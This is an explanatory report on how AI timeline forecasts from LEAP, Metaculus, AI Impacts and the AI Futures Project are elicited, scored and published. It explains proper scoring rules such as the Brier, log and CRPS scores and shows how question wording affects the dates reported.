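# Scoring expert forecasts of AI timelines, and how the scored forecasts become published estimates

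## From an expert's belief to a published timeline

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to reach some milestone by a given date. A forecaster can give a single probability, such as 30% by the end of 2030, or a probability distribution over the arrival date. Readers usually see only the distribution's median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have been reached. Researchers have collected such forecasts in surveys for more than a decade, and open websites and standing expert panels now collect them too. The dates matter because they determine how much time society, regulators and developers have to solve safety problems, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) notes in a Hungarian account of one survey.

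The usual milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, but "timelines" can also refer to other milestones. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger thezvi distinguishes between the time until a system has certain capabilities, the time until it changes the physical world, and the time until human decisions can no longer alter the course of events. Two people who agree can therefore give dates ten years apart because they are referring to different milestones.

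A median can also leave out part of the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports AGI forecasts made in spring 2026 by experts on the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and by 2065 it is about 60%. These figures are approximate because the medians need not come from the same expert. The overall chance passes 50% between 2050 and 2065, so a headline of "AGI by 2050" would give too early a date.

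### Why experts may misstate a forecast

The organiser, who writes the questions, scores the answers and pays, sees only what the forecaster types. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why this may not be what the forecaster believes. Busy people devote little time to surveys, and even those who think hard may use their answers to express a preference about AI. The time people spent on LEAP's first three surveys varied, with a median of 44 minutes for experts, 29 for members of the public and 90 for superforecasters, who have top accuracy records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

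Reputation and advocacy can distort an answer as well. A professor who has said in print that AGI is fifty years away may be reluctant to answer 2035. Forecasters also have a reason to name an early date if they want regulation quickly, or a late one if they fear hasty regulation. If only the top few forecasters win prizes, someone in the middle of the field may do better with a bold answer that could win than with an honest one that probably won't.

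Hasty answers are less of a problem than biased ones for whoever combines the forecasts, because some errors from haste are random and cancel out. If most of a panel shares a motive, it pushes their answers in the same direction, and averaging does not remove that bias.

### Proper and incentive-compatible

Suppose an expert believes that a milestone has a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and the organiser will pay for accuracy afterwards. One scheme pays $100 times the probability that the expert gave to whatever happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the help page of a forecasting website, uses a rule of this kind as its example of what to avoid. An honest report of 30% earns $30 if the milestone arrives and $70 if it does not, or $58 on average. A report of 0% earns $70 on average, so the expert expects to earn more by calling the milestone impossible than by reporting what they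 believe.

Suppose the organiser instead uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the milestone arrives, 0 if not), and pays $100 minus $100 times that score. The expert then maximises their expected payment by reporting their true belief. A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that no other report does as well.

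| Reported chance | Expected pay, naive rule | Expected pay, Brier rule | Brier rule, plus a $10 private gain from reporting 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $70 | $70 | $70 |
| 30% (the true belief) | $58 | $79 | $79 |
| 50% | $50 | $75 | $85 |

The last column adds an incentive that the scoring rule leaves out. Suppose the panel publishes its members' names, and the expert, who campaigns for early regulation, would value being on record at 50% or more as much as receiving $10. The expert's best report is now 50%. The Brier score is still proper, but the arrangement around it is no longer incentive-compatible. An arrangement is incentive-compatible if honest reporting is the forecaster's best choice once everything is counted: the score, the payment and the use that others make of the answer.

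A small private gain can outweigh the incentive to report honestly. Under this rule, a report 20 percentage points away from the expert's belief costs the expert $4 on average, and a report 10 points away costs $1. The organiser could restore the incentive by multiplying the payments by ten, which would make the honest report worth $790 and the inflated one $760, including the private gain, but only if that gain stays at $10.

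Some evidence suggests that proper scores help in practice. Murphy and colleagues cite a 2021 study, co-written by one of them, in which forecasters gave more accurate answers under proper scoring than without incentives.

### The steps between belief and headline

A forecast goes through seven steps on its way to the reader, and honesty or accuracy can suffer at any of them.

1. The organiser writes the question, fixing the milestone, the dates and the evidence that will count.
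2. The organiser chooses a scoring rule. Metaculus builds its scores on the log score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened.
3. Somebody decides, under stated criteria, what the outcome was. This is the question's resolution.
4. The organiser turns scores into money, a rank, or nothing at all.
5. An aggregator, which may be a person, a formula or a platform, combines many forecasts into one. LEAP mostly reports the median answer. Metaculus uses a time-weighted median.
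6. Forecasters revise their answers, or somebody adjusts the result. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) describes "all-things-considered" forecasts, in which the authors make their own adjustments to what their models produce.
7. Somebody publishes an estimate, usually with a headline and a summary.

A summary can misdescribe forecasts even when every earlier step has gone well. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a summary of a LEAP survey that included superforecasters' views on when AI would beat the institute's own forecasting benchmark. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment objected that "bullish" was the wrong word for those views and that the summary left out nuance from the full report. Good Judgment's business is superforecasting, so it has an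 interest in how AI compares with superforecasters. Still, its complaint is about the summary, and no scoring rule for the forecasters could have prevented the problem.

For long-range questions, estimates are also published before the forecasts behind them can be scored. The institute published its 2050 median in 2026, but the question may not resolve for decades, so anyone who uses that number now is relying on an unscored forecast.

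### Who makes the forecasts, and who scores them

LEAP has the most deliberate scoring arrangement of the main sources. It started in June 2025 and sends its members new questions about once a month, in rounds called waves. At launch it had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public also answer the questions. The institute looked for experts among highly cited authors, contributors to leading AI models, staff of policy organisations and people on TIME magazine's lists of influential figures in AI, and let invitees recommend others.

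Murphy and colleagues wanted to recruit the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. Those people are a sensible choice for a study of expert opinion, but they may not be good forecasters. The institute weights the answers so that the experts who joined resemble the original list of candidates in observable characteristics. This weighting left the main conclusions unchanged, but it cannot correct for traits the institute did not observe, such as an unusually strong opinion about AI.

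LEAP's members see the resolution criteria when they answer, and their rewards depend on proper scoring rules. However, Murphy and colleagues make this claim for "timely forecasting questions", a description that fits a question about a benchmark result at the end of 2026 but hardly fits one about a date around 2050.

Metaculus is a forecasting platform open to anyone, according to The Decoder. It scores each forecast in proportion to how long the forecast stands, and publishes the combined forecast as its Community Prediction. Its two best-known AGI questions are scored this way, but forecasters can expect their scores only after the questions resolve. About 1,800 people have forecast on the easier of the two.

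AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio reports that the group's fourth survey went to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. The group received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in those venues. The survey dates from December 2024 but was not published until September 2026.

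According to Murphy and colleagues, payments in the AI Impacts studies published in 2018 and 2024 did not depend on accuracy. A respondent who typed the first year that came to mind earned as much as one who spent an hour on the question. The results are best read as what researchers say when they are not rewarded for accuracy.

The AI Futures Project is a small group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. It publishes dates under its members' own names and revises them several times a year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. (An AI system counts as one when a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.) *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) reported only slightly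 shorter timelines, based on better evidence.

These forecasts come from models and judgement, and the published method includes no scoring rule. The same few people make, aggregate and publish the forecasts, and in their latest update they call for a pause in frontier AI development. None of this shows that they skew their dates, but readers have to rely on the forecasters' reputation instead of the scores available elsewhere.

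### How far apart the current dates are

The newest figures come from November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. LEAP's latest AGI dates are still those from spring, because its next wave, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, dealt with catastrophes and other harms.

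The Metaculus dates need some caution because a copy of the question list from 26 July 2026 shows September 2027 and November 2030, while other July figures for the same two questions are August 2028 and October 2032.

| Source | When people answered | Milestone | Headline date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
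| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | 2027 or 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First "general" AI | 2030 or 2032 |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| LEAP superforecasters, in Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts, in Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
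| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | December 2024 | Every occupation is open to automation | 2098 |

The first and last rows are 71 years apart, and much of that gap comes from differences in the milestones. The two AI Impacts rows, for example, come from the same survey but differ by 56 years. One would expect machines that beat people at every task to be able to do every job, and the researchers who ran the survey say they do not know why the gap is so large. Metaculus' stronger question uses another kind of milestone. It requires one unified system that can, among other things, pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, according to the criteria that the prediction market Manifold copied.

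Different definitions do not explain all of the difference between the forecasts, though. AI that can automate all white-collar work is fairly close to LEAP's AGI, which must outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a limited cost. Lifland and colleagues give the first a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the LEAP experts' answers imply only about a 20% chance of LEAP's AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). Some of that difference may be the time a panel needs to agree that AGI exists, but a delay of more than a decade is hard to believe.

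Part of the remaining difference comes from when people answered. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reported that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI models. Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher then moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to thezvi. LEAP's experts had answered six months before the report, and the AI Impacts respondents almost two years before.

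The report may not justify so large a revision. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check it. thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam uses OpenAI and Google data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that AI systems do far worse on real work than such forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing.

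Scored forecasts are not consistently later than unscored ones. Metaculus scores its forecasters and shows some of the earliest dates in the table, while the latest date comes from a survey whose earlier rounds paid respondents the same for good and bad answers.

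## Choosing a scoring rule for dates and probabilities

An organiser can choose among infinitely many proper scoring rules. They differ in how heavily they penalise a false report, and so in how strong an outside motive to misreport they can offset. The differences are greatest for small probabilities, such as the chance that AGI arrives within the next two years.

### Scoring a yes-or-no question

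Suppose the question is whether a milestone will arrive by the end of 2030. A forecaster believes the chance is p and reports r. The Brier score is (1 − r)² if the milestone arrives and r² if it doesn't, and lower is better. The forecaster therefore expects a score of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The term p(1 − p) depends only on the belief, so the forecaster can't change it by reporting something else. The other term, (r − p)², is the cost of misreporting. It is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, which proves that the Brier score is strictly proper. (Brier's original version of 1950 runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, which doubles every cost.)

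The log score is ln r if the milestone arrives and ln(1 − r) if it doesn't. It is never above zero, and higher is better. Someone who believes p but reports r expects to lose, compared with an honest report,

p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative because ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Substituting r/p and (1 − r)/(1 − p) for x shows that the negative of the divergence is at most (r − p) + (p − r), which is zero. Equality requires r = p, so the log score is also strictly proper.

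### Every proper rule comes from a convex curve

Both proofs are cases of one general result. Let G(p) be the score that an honest forecaster with belief p expects, with higher scores being better. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, put a 1971 result of Savage's into rigorous form: apart from some technical conditions, a rule is proper exactly when G is convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl, and the rule pays

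- G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) if the milestone arrives
- G(r) − rG′(r) if it does not

where G′(r) is the slope of the curve at the reported chance. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy had characterised the proper rules for a finite set of outcomes as early as 1956.

On a graph of G, a forecaster who believes p but reports r has an expected score equal to the height at p of the line tangent to the curve at r. A convex curve never dips below its tangent lines, so this score can't exceed G(p), the expected score for honesty. The gap between the curve and the line at p is the expected score lost by reporting r instead of p. If the curve has no straight stretches, the gap is zero only when r = p, so the rule is strictly proper.

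G(p) is the expected score from honestly reporting a probability p. It equals −p(1 − p) for the Brier score with its sign reversed, and p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) for the log score. The more sharply the curve of G bends at a probability, the more a small misreport lowers the expected score. The Brier curve bends equally everywhere, so a misreport of five percentage points lowers the expected score by the same amount at 5% as at 50%. The log curve bends about 13 times as sharply at 2% as at 50%.

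An organiser can choose between the Brier score and the log score by asking what decisions people will make with the forecasts. Suppose a government will pay for emergency preparations if the chance of AGI by 2028 is above 1%. A forecaster who believes 2% but reports 0.1% would lead it to the wrong decision. Gneiting and Raftery describe how a proper rule can be read as a weighted collection of such thresholds. A false report worsens the forecaster's expected score at every threshold between the report and the belief. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score weights a threshold q by 1/(q(1 − q)), so a 1% threshold counts about 25 times as much as a 50% threshold.

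Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, accordingly treat the choice of rule as a value judgement. An organiser who picks the log score judges 1% and 0.1% to be quite different forecasts, while one who picks the Brier score judges them to be very similar. (They also match each rule with a method of combining forecasts.)

### Small chances of very early AI

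Suppose an expert believes there is a 2% chance of AGI by the end of 2028. The table gives the expected penalty for reporting a different probability.

| Reported chance | Expected cost, Brier | Expected cost, log |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (the true belief) | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.0064 | 0.051 |
| 0.1% | 0.0004 | 0.041 |

If an expert believes an event has a 2% chance, reporting 10% adds about 18 times as much to the expected Brier penalty as reporting 0.1%. The added penalty is the square of the distance between the report and the belief, and 10% is eight percentage points away while 0.1% is less than two. Under the log score, the two false reports add nearly the same expected penalty, because the log score responds to ratios as well as distances. Reporting 0.1% turns a chance of one in 50 into one in 1,000, which is a large change in ratio despite the small distance.

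The two columns are in different units, so they don't show that the log score is a hundred times as strict. One way to make them comparable is to divide the log score by about 2.8, which makes the difference in expected score between certainty and a coin-flip belief the same under both rules. If the payment is $100 minus $100 times the Brier score, the expert who believes 2% but reports 0.1% loses about 4 cents on average, compared with about $1.48 under the rescaled log score. Neither sum would deter someone with a strong motive to misreport, but 4 cents would not deter even someone who merely finds 2% embarrassing, or who can't be bothered to work out whether their belief is nearer to 2% or to 0.1%.

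The log score has only a limited advantage here. If the expert is right that AGI has a 2% chance of arriving by 2028, it fails to arrive in 98 cases out of 100, and in all of those a forecaster who said 0.1% scores better than one who said 2% under either rule. The honest forecaster comes out ahead only on average over many questions. For that lead to reach twice its standard deviation, the two would have to answer roughly 420 independent questions of this kind under the log score and 870 under the Brier score. No panel asks that many questions about very early AI. Forecasters therefore have a reason to be honest because of the scores they expect, but their actual scores will hardly ever show who was honest about a 2% chance.

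The log score also has the drawback that its penalties, unlike the Brier score's, have no limit. A forecaster who reports 0% for something that then happens gets minus infinity, and no later accuracy can make up for it. As Young points out in *Scoring Rules*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, the log score punishes overconfidence more than underconfidence. Someone who believes 80% loses 0.044 on average by reporting 90% but only 0.026 by reporting 70%, whereas under the Brier score the loss is 0.01 either way. Young thinks forecasters may therefore be tempted to err on the side of caution. A proper rule gives them no reason to do that if they care only about their average score, but people who dislike risk might still do it.

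### Scoring a date by its percentiles

To score forecasts of when a milestone will arrive, the organiser can ask each forecaster for a few percentiles of their distribution and apply the quantile score to each percentile. The forecaster gives a date q for the percentile at level α (0.25 for the 25th percentile). If the milestone arrives after q, the penalty is α times the number of years between q and the arrival. If it arrives before q, the penalty is (1 − α) times that number.

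Under this rule, forecasters also minimize their expected penalty by reporting the percentile they actually believe. Moving q slightly later lowers the penalty at rate α if the milestone arrives after q, and raises it at rate 1 − α if it arrives before. The expected gain and loss balance only where the forecaster believes the chance of an arrival before q is exactly α.

LEAP's median expert gave 2039, 2050 and 2065 as the quartiles for AGI. If AGI arrives in 2032, the penalties are:

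| Percentile | Date given | Error | Weight | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 2039 | 7 years too late | 0.75 | 5.25 |
| 50th | 2050 | 18 years too late | 0.50 | 9 |
| 75th | 2065 | 33 years too late | 0.25 | 8.25 |

The 75th percentile misses by much more than the other two, yet its penalty is smaller than the median's. A 75th percentile should be later than the outcome three times out of four, so the rule penalizes errors in that direction lightly. The weights reverse if the outcome is later than all three estimates. For an arrival in 2080, the penalties would be 10.25 for the 25th percentile, 15 for the median and 11.25 for the 75th percentile.

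The outer two penalties can also be read as a single score for the range, which shows why forecasters can't gain by making the range too narrow. Gneiting and Raftery recommend an interval score that adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing it. For a 50% range, each year of the miss counts four times. The range from 2039 to 2065 is 26 years wide and misses 2032 by seven years, so it scores 26 + 28 = 54, which is four times the sum of the two quantile penalties. Cutting a year off the early end always lowers the score by one point for width, but raises it by four if AGI comes before the range starts. At an honest 25th percentile, the chance of that is one in four, so the two effects cancel on average.

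However, quartiles leave the early tail unscored. Two experts who both answer 2039, 2050 and 2065 always receive the same penalties, even if one gives AGI before 2030 a 0.1% chance and the other gives it 15%. Murphy and colleagues fit a standard curve to each expert's percentiles to draw a full distribution for the panel, and they warn that the results may be less reliable below the 25th percentile and above the 75th. An estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 taken from such a curve would depend mostly on the curve's shape, and no expert would have been rewarded for getting it right. An organiser who wants to know about very early AI should ask for that probability directly, or at least for a 5th percentile.

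### Scoring the whole distribution

Some platforms ask for a complete probability curve over the possible dates. The organiser can apply the log score to this curve by replacing the probability of the outcome with the curve's height (its probability density) at the date when the milestone arrives. The rule remains strictly proper.

Scoring forecasters by the density they gave to the correct date, or by the probability they gave to dates within a year of it, is simpler but not proper. Both rules encourage forecasters to concentrate their probability on the dates they think most likely. Gneiting and Raftery measured this effect using 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, made two days ahead in the first half of 2000. Each forecast came from five runs of a weather model. The spread of the five runs was too narrow, as actual errors were about 1.55 times as large as it implied.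 Gneiting and Raftery then calculated which multiple of the spread gave the best average score under each rule. Under four proper rules, the best multiple ranged from 1.62 to 2.41. Under the density rule it was a twentieth, and under a rule that scored the probability within one millibar of the outcome it was a fiftieth. An organiser who scored timelines in the second way would encourage forecasters to name a single year with near certainty.

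The same experiment shows that proper rules agree only about honest forecasts of the right shape. The log score was best at a factor of 2.41 and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), also a proper rule, at 1.62. They differed because a simple bell curve did not fit the weather perfectly and the log score penalises surprises in the tails more heavily. Someone who uses a ready-made curve for an AI timeline would likewise have reason to draw it wider under the log score than under the CRPS.

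The CRPS extends the Brier score to dates. For every year, it takes the forecast chance that the milestone will have arrived by then, compares it with 1 or 0, and squares the difference. It then adds up all the squares. With finer steps the sum becomes an integral:

CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy

Here F(y) is the forecast chance of arrival by date y, x is the actual date, and 1{y ≥ x} equals 1 from that date onwards and 0 before it. A lower CRPS is better, and for dates it is measured in years. If the forecaster names a single date with certainty, the CRPS is the number of years between that date and the actual one. It also equals twice the average of the quantile penalties over all percentiles, so scoring three quartiles is a coarse version of the CRPS.

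Gneiting and Raftery show that the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, but a forecast that allows for AGI never arriving has no finite mean. If a forecast levels off at a cumulative probability of 80% and AGI does arrive, each further year adds 0.04 to the score, without end. The organiser therefore has to stop counting at some date, such as 2100, and the score ignores differences between forecasts after that date.

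The log score and the CRPS also score near misses differently. The log score is local, meaning it depends only on the density at the actual outcome. The CRPS is global, meaning it depends on the whole distribution, and it gives credit for probability placed near the outcome. Young illustrates the difference with two forecasts of the goals in a soccer match, and the same difference applies to timelines. Suppose two forecasters assign probabilities to whole years and the milestone arrives in 2032.

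| Forecast | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 45% on 2031, 10% on 2032, 45% on 2033 | −2.30 | 0.41 years |
| 45% on 2027, 10% on 2032, 45% on 2060 | −2.30 | 6.68 years |

Most people would say that the first forecaster did better. The argument for the local score is that a forecaster should be judged only on the probability they gave to what happened. Gneiting and Raftery cite Bernardo, who held this view in 1979. He showed that, under some conditions, the log score is the only proper local rule, apart from versions that rescale it or add terms the forecaster can't affect. Gneiting and Raftery call his view debatable and note that atmospheric scientists have preferred scores that reward probability placed near the outcome. For a yes-or-no question the distinction disappears, because the probability of one answer fixes the probability of the other.

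The case for a global score seems stronger for timelines. A reader who plans for AGI in 2031 loses little if it comes in 2032, and the exact year often depends on small details of the resolution criteria. A nearly correct forecast is therefore useful to that reader, but a local score gives no credit for being close.

Metaculus considered switching to a global score when it redesigned its scores and surveyed its users. Many found it odd that a local score does not reward forecasts for being closer to the outcome, but many also found global scores unintuitive for distributions with two peaks. Global scores are also somewhat more complex. The survey results were "fairly split", and Metaculus kept the local log score it had always used. When it assessed its own record on AI, however, it used the CRPS, a global score, for questions with a range of possible answers, and reported 0.096 for its Community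 Prediction against 0.172 for a flat distribution. Its forecasters were earning points under one rule while the site reported their combined accuracy under another. Honest reports are best under both rules, but a forecaster with limited time might work on different parts of the curve depending on which rule is used.

### LEAP's rules

According to Murphy and colleagues, LEAP scores probabilities with the Brier score, percentiles with a version of the quantile score that Jose and Winkler described in 2009, and single-number estimates with squared error. They give no reason for preferring the Brier score to the log score. The Brier score gives experts only a weak incentive to report very small probabilities accurately. That may not matter much for a question about 2040 on which most experts answer between 30% and 80%, but it would matter for questions about catastrophes if the institute scores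 them the same way.

Squared error is proper in a narrower sense, because it rewards forecasters for reporting the mean of their distribution, not the median. The difference can be large for dates. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to 2030, 20% to 2040 and 20% to 2090. The median is 2030 but the mean is 2044, so answering 2044 gives the best expected score under squared error. LEAP asks for single numbers on questions such as what share of the panel will regard hallucination as a serious limitation of AI in 2030. The gap is likely to be smaller there, but it is still wrong to read the answers as medians.

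Normalising the scores could cause a bigger problem. Murphy and colleagues plan to do this so that hard and easy questions count fairly, and they describe subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. Subtracting other people's average score does no harm, because the forecaster can't change it. Division is riskier if the divisor depends on the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery make the related point that "skill scores", which divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the largest improvement possible, are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper.

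Suppose half of a panel reports 5% and the other half 15%. If the milestone arrives, their Brier scores are about 0.90 and 0.72, with a standard deviation of 0.09. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.0025 and 0.0225, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Dividing by these standard deviations makes errors count nine times as heavily when the milestone doesn't arrive. A forecaster who believes 10% would then get the best expected result by reporting about 1.2%. The institute had not published its full method when the paper came out, so its normalisation may avoid this problem, for example by fixing the divisor for each question before anyone knows the outcome.

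### Metaculus' rules and limits

Metaculus prefers the log score because it is more sensitive to probabilities below 10% or above 90%, and one of the site's aims is to forecast unlikely events with large consequences. Metaculus converts the log score into two other scores that are easier to read.

The Baseline score compares a forecast with pure chance. For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus calculates it as 100 × (1 + log₂ P), where P is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 50% always scores 0, and certainty in the right answer would score 100. The Baseline score is still proper because it only rescales the log score and adds a constant. The expert who believes the probability is 2% expects a score of +86 from reporting 2%, +80 from reporting 0.1% and +78 from reporting 10%.

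Metaculus scales the range of a date question to length 1. The Baseline score is then 50 times the difference between the log of the forecast density at the outcome and the log of a flat density. Metaculus chose the multiplier of 50 so that average scores on date questions roughly match those on yes-or-no questions.

The Peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else on the same question by subtracting the others' average log score from the forecaster's own and multiplying the difference by 100. If three people report 10%, 20% and 40% and the milestone arrives, their Peer scores are −104, 0 and +104. The scores on a question always sum to zero. As long as the others do not react to a forecaster's report, the report cannot change their average, so forecasters still maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe. The comparison also adjusts for question difficulty, which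 matters when people answer different sets of questions.

An older score instead compared each forecaster with the Community Prediction. Most people did worse than it, and Metaculus found that this demoralised many of them and that the negative scores discouraged people from entering tournaments. The Peer score also lets Metaculus improve how it combines forecasts into the published estimate without changing anybody's score.

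Finally, Metaculus accepts yes-or-no forecasts only between 0.1% and 99.9%, which keeps the worst Baseline score at −897. The median score was +17 in November 2023, so one such miss cancels the gains from more than 50 typical questions. The limit doesn't affect someone who believes 2%, but someone who believes 0.01% or 0.001% does best by entering 0.1%, so the score gives them no reason to work out which it is. The site also can't publish a probability below 0.1%, however sure its forecasters are that AGI will not arrive next month.

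On date questions, Metaculus adds a flat density of 0.01 to every forecast, so no date can produce an infinite penalty. On a question that covers 75 years on an evenly spaced scale, this spreads about 1% of probability over the whole range, or roughly 0.013% for each year. The addition slightly weakens the incentive to describe the tails. For example, it already puts 0.4% on the last 30 years of the range, so a forecaster who sees only a 0.3% chance of arrival in those years does slightly better by entering zero there and using the probability elsewhere. The distortion can't be much more than a percentage point in total, but that may be most of the probability a forecaster gives to very early AI.

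The density also has a ceiling of about 35, so on the same 75-year question, a forecaster who is certain of the date has to spread the probability over slightly more than two years. That makes very confident forecasters look less confident than they are, but the ceiling also limits artificial spikes in the forecast. Gneiting and Raftery describe a 2005 forecasting competition in which the outcomes could take only certain values, and the log score encouraged entrants to put artificially tall spikes on those values. An AI question could have the same weakness if, for example, it can resolve only on the days when some organisation publishes its results.

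Probability beyond the end of the range needs separate treatment. If a question's range ends in 2100 and the milestone has not arrived by then, Metaculus scores the total probability that the forecaster placed after 2100, as if the question had been whether the milestone would arrive after that year. Forecasters therefore have a reason to get that total right, but no reason to divide it accurately between dates such as 2110 and "never".

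Points also have to be on the same scale on both sides of the bound. If an organiser used the yes-or-no formula for outcomes beyond the range and the date formula for outcomes within it, the same change in log score would be worth almost three times as many points outside the range as within it. Someone who believed there was a 20% chance of no arrival by 2100 would then get the best expected score by reporting 42%, even though each formula is proper on its own. Metaculus sets its chance baseline for date questions at 5% beyond each open end, which suggests that it scores both sides on the date scale.

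## Writing the question and scoring it over a long wait

A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for an honest answer to the question the organiser will resolve. For AGI, that question can differ a lot from the one readers have in mind, and the organiser may not resolve it until decades after the forecast.

### Three questions about AGI

Some predictions have no scoring criteria. The *State of AI Report 2026*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published in October, ends its nine predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that Benaich doesn't define AGI, although he marks his own predictions every year. He counted two of last year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. His rule requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them, but "AGI 2027" has none. Whoever marks it will have to choose a definition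 after seeing what happened.

Metaculus and LEAP set their conditions in advance. This report takes the criteria for Metaculus' weaker question from an early copy, made when the question was still titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, before Metaculus added "weakly general". It takes the criteria for the stronger question from Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that copied them from Metaculus.

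| | Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | Manifold's copy of Metaculus, "general" AI | LEAP, AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver award | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | None |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to; 75th percentile in SAT mathematics | 90% on average in a large set of exam questions; 90% of interview-level coding problems at the first attempt | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
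| Other abilities | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a model car from written instructions | None |
| Cost and availability | No limit | No limit | On sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |
| Who decides | A demonstration or the developers' credible statement; a vote of three people in a dispute | A demonstration, the developers' credible statement or a vote of three people, whichever comes first | More than half of the panel |
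| Date recorded | First public description of the system | First public description of the system | When more than half of the panel agrees |

LEAP's question and the stronger Metaculus question could resolve in either order. An AI service that did all office work cheaply but couldn't control a robot would meet LEAP's definition but fail Metaculus's model-car test. A research system that was very expensive to run could pass all four Metaculus tests but exceed LEAP's cost limit. A forecaster could therefore honestly give 2040 for one question and 2050 for the other. Traders in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put a 76% chance on the Metaculus tests being too easy, but only seven people had traded, and the market resolves on its creator's opinion of what counts as AGI.

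Naming a specific test makes a question easier to resolve only while people agree on what passing would mean. The weaker question relies on the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), resolved as "Ambiguous" in March 2025. Somebody may still have to judge whether an AI system would have won that medal, so forecasters on the AGI question have to predict this judgement as well as the technology.

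A question's criteria can also change after people have made forecasts. Manifold's copy of the stronger question requires at least 75% in every subject of the exam questions as well as a 90% average. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a copy from March 2026, includes only the average, so Metaculus probably dropped the minimum after Manifold copied the text. An AI system that averaged 93% but scored 70% in its worst subject would fail the first version of this criterion and pass the second. A forecast made under the stricter wording and never updated now applies to an easier question.

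LEAP's wording is inconsistent too. The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the spring survey defines AGI as in the table. A footnote to the post instead defines the AGI date as the first year in which an AI product on the market outperforms the best people at nearly all the non-physical tasks in their jobs. The footnote requires more skill but has no cost limit, and an AI system could do the vast majority of all tasks while failing badly in a few occupations. The footnote also uses the date of the system itself, whereas the main text uses the date of the panel's agreement, which could come years later.

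An expert could reasonably give quite different years under the two definitions. Forecasts can be scored only against the wording the panel saw, so anyone who quotes the 2050 median should take the definition from the survey question, not from the post's summary. Leaving the decision to the panel also causes problems, because forecasters then have to predict one another.

### Converting "2050, if before 2100"

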